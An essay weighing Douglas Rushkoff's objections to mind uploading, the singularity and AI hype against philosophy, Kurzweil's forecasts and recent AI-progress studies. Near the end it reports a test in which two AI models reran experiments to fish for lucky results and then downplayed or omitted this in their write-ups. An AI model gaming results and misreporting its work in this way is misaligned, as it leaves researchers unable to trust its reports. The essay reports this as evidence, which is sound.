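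A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the 140,000 in Eon's fly model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it has 100 trillion or more synapses, at least two million times the model's 50 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest detailed map of mouse brain covered a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample was about the same size, or 0.00007% of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

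Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The price has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project, largely through automation, so money may not be the lasting obstacle. A harder problem is that a wiring map doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each connection works. Researchers can measure this in living animals, but they have not yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Rushkoff's remark about the jazz club, that we understand some of the differences and not others, is a fair description of the field.

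### Would an upload be conscious?

Even a perfect emulation might have no experiences. According to *Biostasis*, a research roadmap, some researchers think an emulation would have experiences if it computed what the brain's parts compute. Others think the hardware itself would have to reproduce the physical interactions between those parts, which an ordinary computer might not do.

Rushkoff came close to this problem at the 2015 IBM event, when he objected to the idea that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, "has" confidence. Michael Karasick, an IBM vice president, was explaining the system, which combined hundreds of scoring methods to rank possible answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. IBM called this estimate "confidence". In the transcript from Virtual Futures, Rushkoff says that he can live with that word but is "hung up on the word 'has'", arguing that reporting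 a probability is very different from having confidence. Karasick had no problem with "has", but he agreed that Watson was a computer program that produced probabilities, and later said he worried that people would ascribe intelligence or free will to such systems. Their disagreement was about whether IBM's way of talking about Watson did any harm.

Martine Rothblatt thought people would argue "until the end of time" about whether a mind clone was conscious, while society worked out a rough consensus, as it has with animals. She pointed out that people disagree about what goes on in a dog's mind, but most American states make it a felony to throw one out of a car. The sociologist Steve Fuller compared the question to the long struggles of women and ethnic minorities for citizenship. He suggested that a sophisticated Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, could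 decide which machines to admit. Rushkoff said that worrying about whether algorithms would mind being turned off was a distraction when they could already crash the stock market. Fuller replied that this was "just the problem with capitalism" and that the question of machine agency remained.

Rothblatt's and Fuller's proposals could help a society decide how to treat software, but they would be of little use to someone deciding whether to have his brain sliced. He needs to know whether anybody will wake up, and his friends' opinion of the upload can't settle that. An accurate upload would insist that it was conscious, because it would copy the processes that make the original say so. Rushkoff's distinction between reporting an experience and having one therefore matters more for uploads than it did for Watson.

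The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the upload's report would probably be true. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that work identically, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems absurd, or fade slowly while the person went on sincerely describing vivid experiences. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind, and concludes that consciousness would probably survive. The philosopher John Searle thought it would gradually disappear. Some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, so people can be wrong about their own experience in this way, though these patients' brains aren't working normally. Chalmers' argument makes conscious uploads more plausible but doesn't prove that they are possible.

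The philosopher Susan Schneider is more sceptical. She told Nautilus that an uploaded person "wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you", and called uploading "suicide". Her reasons support a weaker conclusion, because she argued that silicon may be unable to support consciousness but said it was too early to tell. She suggested testing this by replacing the parts of a brain responsible for consciousness with chips. That test has the same problem, because a patient with perfect chips would report feeling fine whether or not they were still conscious.

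### Would it be the same person?

Schneider's other argument applies even if uploads are conscious. She asks how anyone could be sure that the patient had survived, and that the upload was not merely "a digital copy of you that now exists while you're dead".

Chalmers illustrates this worry with a thought experiment in a 2010 paper on the singularity. If a scanner could copy a brain without harming it, the original person would get up and go home, and the upload would be somebody else, however similar. It is hard to see how destroying the original would turn the copy into him. This suggests that the slicing method would kill the patient and create a person who mistakenly remembered being him.

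Chalmers is more hopeful about gradual replacement. If doctors replaced 1% of a brain each month, the whole brain would be artificial after 100 months, but it seems wrong to say that the patient died in any particular month. He is reasonably confident, though not certain, that a person would survive this, and says he would be willing to do it.

An argument from small steps can lead to a false conclusion, though. Derek Parfit imagined changing one person into another a few cells at a time, so that no single step seemed fatal but somebody else was there at the end. Gradual uploading is less worrying because the person's memories and character would stay the same throughout. A bigger problem is that if a person survives replacement over 100 months, he presumably also survives it over 100 minutes, and it is not obvious why doing it all at once should be fatal. Chalmers' two arguments therefore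 conflict, and philosophers have not agreed on which to reject.

Parfit thought that survival itself matters less than people believe, and that what matters is the continuation of one's memories and character. On that view, a good copy would provide most of what a person wants from survival. Someone with a week to live might reasonably risk being uploaded, but a healthy thirty-year-old would be foolish to do so, at least until philosophers and neuroscientists know a great deal more.

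### Death and change

Rushkoff would still object even if all these problems were solved. In the Big Think video, he says that uploading feels like an "escape from humanity". He says that other people, babies, moisture and death are all frightening. He understands the appeal of a perfected simulation in which every choice is a yes or a no, but he thinks such a place would be dead.

Rushkoff may well be right about some enthusiasts' motives, but fear of death also sends people to the doctor, and that doesn't discredit medicine. His objection has the same fault as the transhumanist's retort to him. An upload could also live among people rather than alone in a tidy simulation, since Sandberg and Bostrom's plan allows for a robotic body.

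Rushkoff's better argument is about change. In *Team Human* he calls transhumanism "a defiant assertion of the individual against its own impermanence", meaning that life extension, cryonics and uploading all try to keep the present person as he is. He thinks transhumanists treat the cycles of life as inconveniences and miss the chance to learn or let go.

Rushkoff returned to this in "Just Die", an essay of 17 June 2026. He writes that in an upload "life is frozen in place", and compares it to saving the latest version of a Word document. He prefers an idea he takes from the philosopher Spinoza, that a person's vitality lies in the capacity to affect others and be affected by them. The essay also describes his taking 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic found in toad venom. During the second session he felt he could vomit, weep, worry about his achievements or "just die", and he chose to die. He came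 back thinking of the world as a place where people come to die, and as special for that reason.

A drug experience can't show that death is good, but the point about Spinoza doesn't depend on it. That point is a good objection to a stored scan, which affects nobody until someone runs it. A running emulation would be different. Sandberg and Bostrom require a successful human emulation to have a full capacity for learning, so it could make friends, change its mind and regret things. Eon's fly, which hardly learns, is closer to what Rushkoff fears. Backups would also support his complaint to some extent, because a person who could restore last year's version of himself might never have to live with a mistake. That is a reason to be careful with backups, but people can want to stay alive without wanting to stay the same.

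The essay also suggests that letting go is harder than Rushkoff makes it sound. He was helped to accept death by the thought of a young man in the group who had said he was honoured to be there. Rushkoff took him for an admirer and felt that his books had created people who would be there for him at the end. In fact, the young man had no idea who he was. Rushkoff tells the story at his own expense and concludes that the man had appreciated him for better reasons. Still, when he chose to die, he took comfort in believing that some of his work had reached people, which is a modest form of the wish to last.

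Rushkoff's argument is stronger when he turns from individuals to societies. He writes that our civilisation can't tolerate its own temporary nature and needs more people who can model "a graceful exit". Death passes power and property to other people, and if the first uploads were billionaires, they might keep their power and property indefinitely. Inheritance taxes would be useless against owners who never died, so governments would need to tax wealth during life and limit how long anyone could hold power. Those laws would be difficult to pass, but they could address the problem without anyone having to die.

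## Is the singularity a forecast or a religious belief?

Kurzweil has given dates for the singularity. A government that wanted to limit the power of uploaded billionaires would need such dates to know how long it had to prepare. But Rushkoff thinks Kurzweil's dates are part of a prophecy that technologists picked up from Russian mystics and that investors have their own reasons to like.

### Kurzweil's argument

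In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases his argument on positive feedback. People use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so each generation arrives sooner and can do more. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. He thinks this law governs evolution as well as technology. He estimates that the first steps of life took billions of years, while the World Wide Web went from nothing to its 2001 form in under ten years.

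He doesn't expect any single technology to improve forever. A method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, in an S-shaped curve. By then, he says, engineers have found another method that begins a new curve. His main evidence is a chart of how much computing a thousand dollars bought, based on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It covers five methods, from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth method, integrated circuits.

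Kurzweil thinks people underestimate such growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. The Long Now Foundation records one of his examples, the Human Genome Project. Ten years into the fifteen-year plan, sceptics thought events were proving them right, but the project finished on schedule.

Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general. If the rate of progress doubled every ten years, the twenty-first century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil says 20,000, because he thinks the doubling time is shrinking too. Neither number means very much, because nobody has a unit for progress in general comparable to calculations per dollar for computing.

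His two dates are more specific. In the 2016 discussion that Worth published, he predicted that by 2029 computers would have the full range of human intelligence and could pass a demanding Turing test. He dates the singularity, with its billionfold increase in intelligence, to 2045. A billion is about thirty doublings, so computing power that doubled every year would grow by roughly that much between the discussion and 2045. He gave the audience no reason to think intelligence would grow at the same rate.

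The 2029 date has held up well. Kurzweil told the same audience that at a Stanford conference on his prediction, held after his 1999 book, AI experts expected it to take hundreds of years, and a quarter of them said it would never happen. By a Dartmouth conference in 2006, the consensus had dropped to fifty years, while Kurzweil had kept his original date.

A prediction with a date can fail, which is a good sign that it is a forecast. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that the exponential trend proves the singularity is inevitable. No trend can prove that, because each technology's growth levels off and a new technology doesn't always arrive to continue it. Aircraft got faster for half a century, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

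### Cosmists in the hot tub

Rushkoff (2017), in *The Russians aren't coming to Silicon Valley, they're already here*, traces the belief to cosmism, a Russian movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries whose members hoped to achieve immortality, resurrection and space settlement through science. He writes that in the 1980s Soviet scientists and spiritual teachers met their American counterparts at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the Californian coast. The meetings were part of "track two diplomacy", unofficial contacts meant to improve Cold War relations. During what he calls highly psychedelic hot tub sessions, the Californians picked up the cosmist idea that technology could defeat death. He concludes that Silicon Valley is "enacting a religious prophecy", with thinking robots in place of angels.

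In *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley*, Rushkoff (2018) acknowledges that he had yet to see the story documented anywhere else and had pieced it together from interviews with people involved in the programme. The 2017 essay names two of them, describing Robert Schwartz as an Apple entrepreneur and Willis Harman as chief of the Stanford Research Institute. Harman died in 1997, so Rushkoff was drawing on a conversation at least twenty years old. He quotes neither man, and neither essay names a Russian who took part or a technologist who came away with new beliefs.

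The meetings did take place. Jeffrey Kripal's history *Esalen* (2007) covers the institute's Soviet-American exchanges and both sides' interest in psychic powers. Some of the Soviet visitors may well have known about cosmism, since a selection of work by its founder, Nikolai Fedorov, had come out in Moscow in 1982.

Fedorov's own ideas fit the story badly, though. In Rushkoff's version, the cosmists taught a kind of gnosticism, in which the body is the source of sin and people should leave it behind. But Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that the living had a duty to raise all their ancestors bodily from the dead. He also wanted to save everybody who had ever lived, which makes his plan an unlikely source for a billionaire's private escape.

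The dates are a bigger problem. In "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces transhumanism from the ancient search for immortality through Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment to British scientists of the 1920s. One of these scientists, J. D. Bernal, described people living in space with their brains housed in machines in a 1929 book, and Esalen didn't open until 1962. For the singularity itself, Kurzweil cites the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge in 1986. Bostrom and Kurzweil might both prefer scientific ancestors to mystical ones, but that doesn't affect when Bernal and Good published. Californians could read most of these ideas in English before any Russians visited Esalen.

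Rushkoff later moved closer to Bostrom's account. In *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, a review of the book *Survival of the Richest*, Pollen (2024) reports that Rushkoff now traces "the Mindset" to the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution. "The Mindset" is Rushkoff's name for the habit of putting technological progress above human interests. The Esalen meetings may have added contacts and enthusiasm, but they probably didn't supply the ideas.

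Some believers openly treat accelerating change as a religious matter. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Accelerating Change* finds this acceleration foretold in Mormon scripture. In a text published by Edge, Kurzweil describes a more practical motive. He says he began to model technological trends because an invention has to make sense in the world that exists when it is finished, three or four years after the inventor starts.

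Even if Rushkoff is right about where the idea of the singularity came from, its origin doesn't show whether a computer will match human intelligence by 2029. The cosmist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky dreamed of humanity spreading through the cosmos, and in 1903 he published an equation that engineers still use, relating a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. A belief's origin matters more when people have to take the belief on trust. Engineers' confidence in the singularity is some evidence for it if it comes from what they know about computers, but very weak evidence if they got the idea from a spiritual movement, as Rushkoff thinks. In that case, everyone else should judge the forecast by the charts instead.

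### An economy that has to grow

Rushkoff's other explanation is economic. In his Techonomy talk, he said that European towns of the late Middle Ages had local currencies that expired quickly, so people used them to trade and not to save. Kings outlawed these currencies and lent out their own coin at interest. Borrowers then had to pay back more than they had borrowed, so the economy had to grow. Colonies supplied the growth until there was nowhere left to colonize, and business turned to people's attention and data. He said humans are the obstacle because they can't grow exponentially, and "The only place you can go is out of the system itself." His 2018 essay makes the same connection, describing a climax in which humanity is reborn as "pure consciousness or pure capital".

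The part about money is doubtful. If a lender spends the interest he receives on bread, the baker can use the same coins to pay interest of his own, and this can continue without growth. As an example, Rushkoff said Wall Street called Twitter a failure when it was making $2 billion a year in profit, but that was roughly its revenue, and the company was losing money.

His argument about investors is stronger. A company whose share price already assumes enormous growth has to explain where that growth will come from, and the singularity is the biggest story it can tell. This helps explain why the idea gets money and publicity. It doesn't explain why Good and Vinge argued for it, since they had no shares to sell. Investors can also profit from a prediction that turns out to be true.

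Rushkoff (2025), in *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?*, adds that the people who demand growth are more conservative than they look, because they want technology to change quickly so that they can keep their present "near-absolute domination". Danaylov (2019), in *Media Theorist Douglas Rushkoff on Team Human*, summarised a similar view of Rushkoff's, that the singularity is an "industrial age fantasy" of solving our problems.

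*Survival of the Richest*, Rushkoff's 2018 essay, contains the best-known scene in his work, a private session with five rich men from the hedge fund world. They asked, among other things, whether Google was really building a home for Kurzweil's brain, and whether his consciousness would survive the move or a new one would replace it. Kurzweil himself described his job at Google as teaching computers to understand language. Rushkoff concluded that for these men the future of technology was about "just one thing: escape". Yet they spent the rest of the hour on how to control their armed guards after society collapsed, which sounds more like fear of disaster than faith in Kurzweil.

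David Kirkpatrick, who hosted the Techonomy talk, asked how anyone who lived in Guatemala or Honduras could be against growth. "Let's do it," Rushkoff answered, and asked who in the room was mainly working on growth in poor countries. Kirkpatrick said quite a few attendees were. Rushkoff then praised the growth of medieval market towns, contrasted it with the plunder of the Dutch East India Company, and said Kirkpatrick really wanted prosperity and a fairer distribution of wealth. Rushkoff thereby concedes most of the objection, because Honduras is poor on average and Hondurans couldn't become prosperous just by sharing what they have more evenly. They need to produce more or receive a great deal from abroad. Rushkoff's position is easier to defend as opposition to growth for its own sake in countries that are already rich.

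### Cancer, bacteria and doubling times

In the same talk, Rushkoff said, "Nothing in nature grows exponentially except cancer, and then it kills its host." Taken literally, this is false. Bacteria in fresh broth can double every twenty minutes, and epidemics grow exponentially at first. Cancer isn't a very good example either, because tumours tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. But Rushkoff also allowed that exponential growth can happen briefly in nature, until the system regains its balance, and biologists would agree.

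Kurzweil accepts that the growth of any one technology eventually flattens into an S-curve. He and Rushkoff disagree about whether another technology will be ready to start a new S-curve when that happens. Biology can't settle this, because bacteria growing in a broth can't invent a new food source when it runs out.

The rate of growth also matters. Kirkpatrick told Rushkoff that responsible growth and exponential growth were different things, and Rushkoff agreed, but growth at any steady percentage is exponential. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and takes about 78 years to grow tenfold. AI is improving far faster on one well-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it mainly on software tasks.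 METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold rise every year.

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Three more years at the same pace would bring them to 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work, by late 2029. If the trend lasted until 2045, the horizon would exceed the combined hours lived by everyone who has ever lived. So the trend must slow down, or the measure must become meaningless, well before 2045, Kurzweil's second date. His first date, 2029, is close enough that the slowdown may come too late to spoil his prediction.

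### From a religious sign to evidence

In his 2017 essay, Rushkoff dismissed IBM computers' victories over the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He wrote that technologists presented these as scientific proof of a turning point, when each was "really just a religious sign", like seeing the Virgin Mary in a tortilla. He found a calculator that divides faster than a person no more profound than a tractor that ploughs faster than a farmer. At Techonomy, he also said that AI was "kind of a fixed game", because machines won in closed systems that people had set up for them.

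This was a reasonable point about chess. The computer that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and Kurzweil had listed such victories as though each one obviously brought general intelligence closer.

It is no longer reasonable. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s. Nobody had designed these problems to favor a machine or knew the answers beforehand.

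The tractor comparison fails for a different reason. Tractors don't help design new tractors, but AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, and Kurzweil's law depends on this feedback. In early November METR published a study of this feedback at Anthropic. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. A commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had redacted much of the supporting material, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

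Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take thirty, so going from three minutes to thirty was a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but today's models are long past that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

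A more serious worry is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's findings that models designed no new AI evaluations its staff judged useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't train good judgement this way as easily, which supports a version of Rushkoff's remark about closed systems.

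In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could do a whole piece of AI research. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and asked them to invent a new training technique. It compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made the numbers look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, while Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating its own development, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

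Full automation would not necessarily bring on Kurzweil's singularity either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats an intelligence explosion as a separate question, which depends on whether better AI keeps producing enough further progress when computing power is fixed. He considered METR's study strong evidence that automated research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

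Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by about 2029 is a serious forecast, and may even prove a little cautious for some kinds of work. It would look foolish by now if AI had stalled in 2023, whereas someone who sees a religious sign doesn't usually stop believing when the next one fails to appear. His prediction that human intelligence will grow a billionfold by 2045 has much less evidence behind it, because it also depends on advances in brain science that nobody has made, and people who call it inevitable are expressing a faith.

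### Rushkoff tries Claude

In his 2025 essay, Rushkoff admitted that before he used AI seriously, he was terrified of ChatGPT on some days and didn't care about it on others. When a CNN interviewer asked about the unemployment problem, he replied, "what about the unemployment solution?" He said people want money and a meaningful part in society, and few really want a job.

In April 2026, Rushkoff used Claude to rebuild his website and organise a few thousand articles, interviews and recordings into searchable archives. The work took about five hours instead of perhaps a month. He had worried that people would call him a turncoat, and he expected the energy use to rival a return flight to Istanbul. The bill was just under five dollars. He reasoned that even if the company was using four times as much energy as it charged him for, that was twenty dollars' worth, and he wrote that "it was getting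 hard to take an absolutist stance against this tech."

His sum is sensible for running the model, but it leaves out training it and the harm done by mining metals for the chips. He then went to a hackathon in the back room of a vegan restaurant, where his favourite project was a bulletin board where people could give things away and ask for what they needed. It reminded him of the internet in 1994. He still feared that a few billionaires would control the technology, and wrote that a rogue president worried him more than a rogue AI.

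By September he sounded much more hostile. In *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop*, Rushkoff (2026) argues that cryptocurrency was an excuse to sell chips and burn fuel, and that the industry needed another when the crypto market crashed. "AI is just the new face on crypto," he writes. He points out that both businesses count their output in tokens. The two kinds of token have little in common except the name, though, since people buy and sell crypto tokens, while an AI token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.

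Rushkoff's suspicion of the spending on AI is fair, since investors can build too many data centres even for a useful technology, as they laid too much railway track in the nineteenth century. But he goes too far when he says that AI became the new space race "even without a demonstrated function", because AI had built his website five months earlier.
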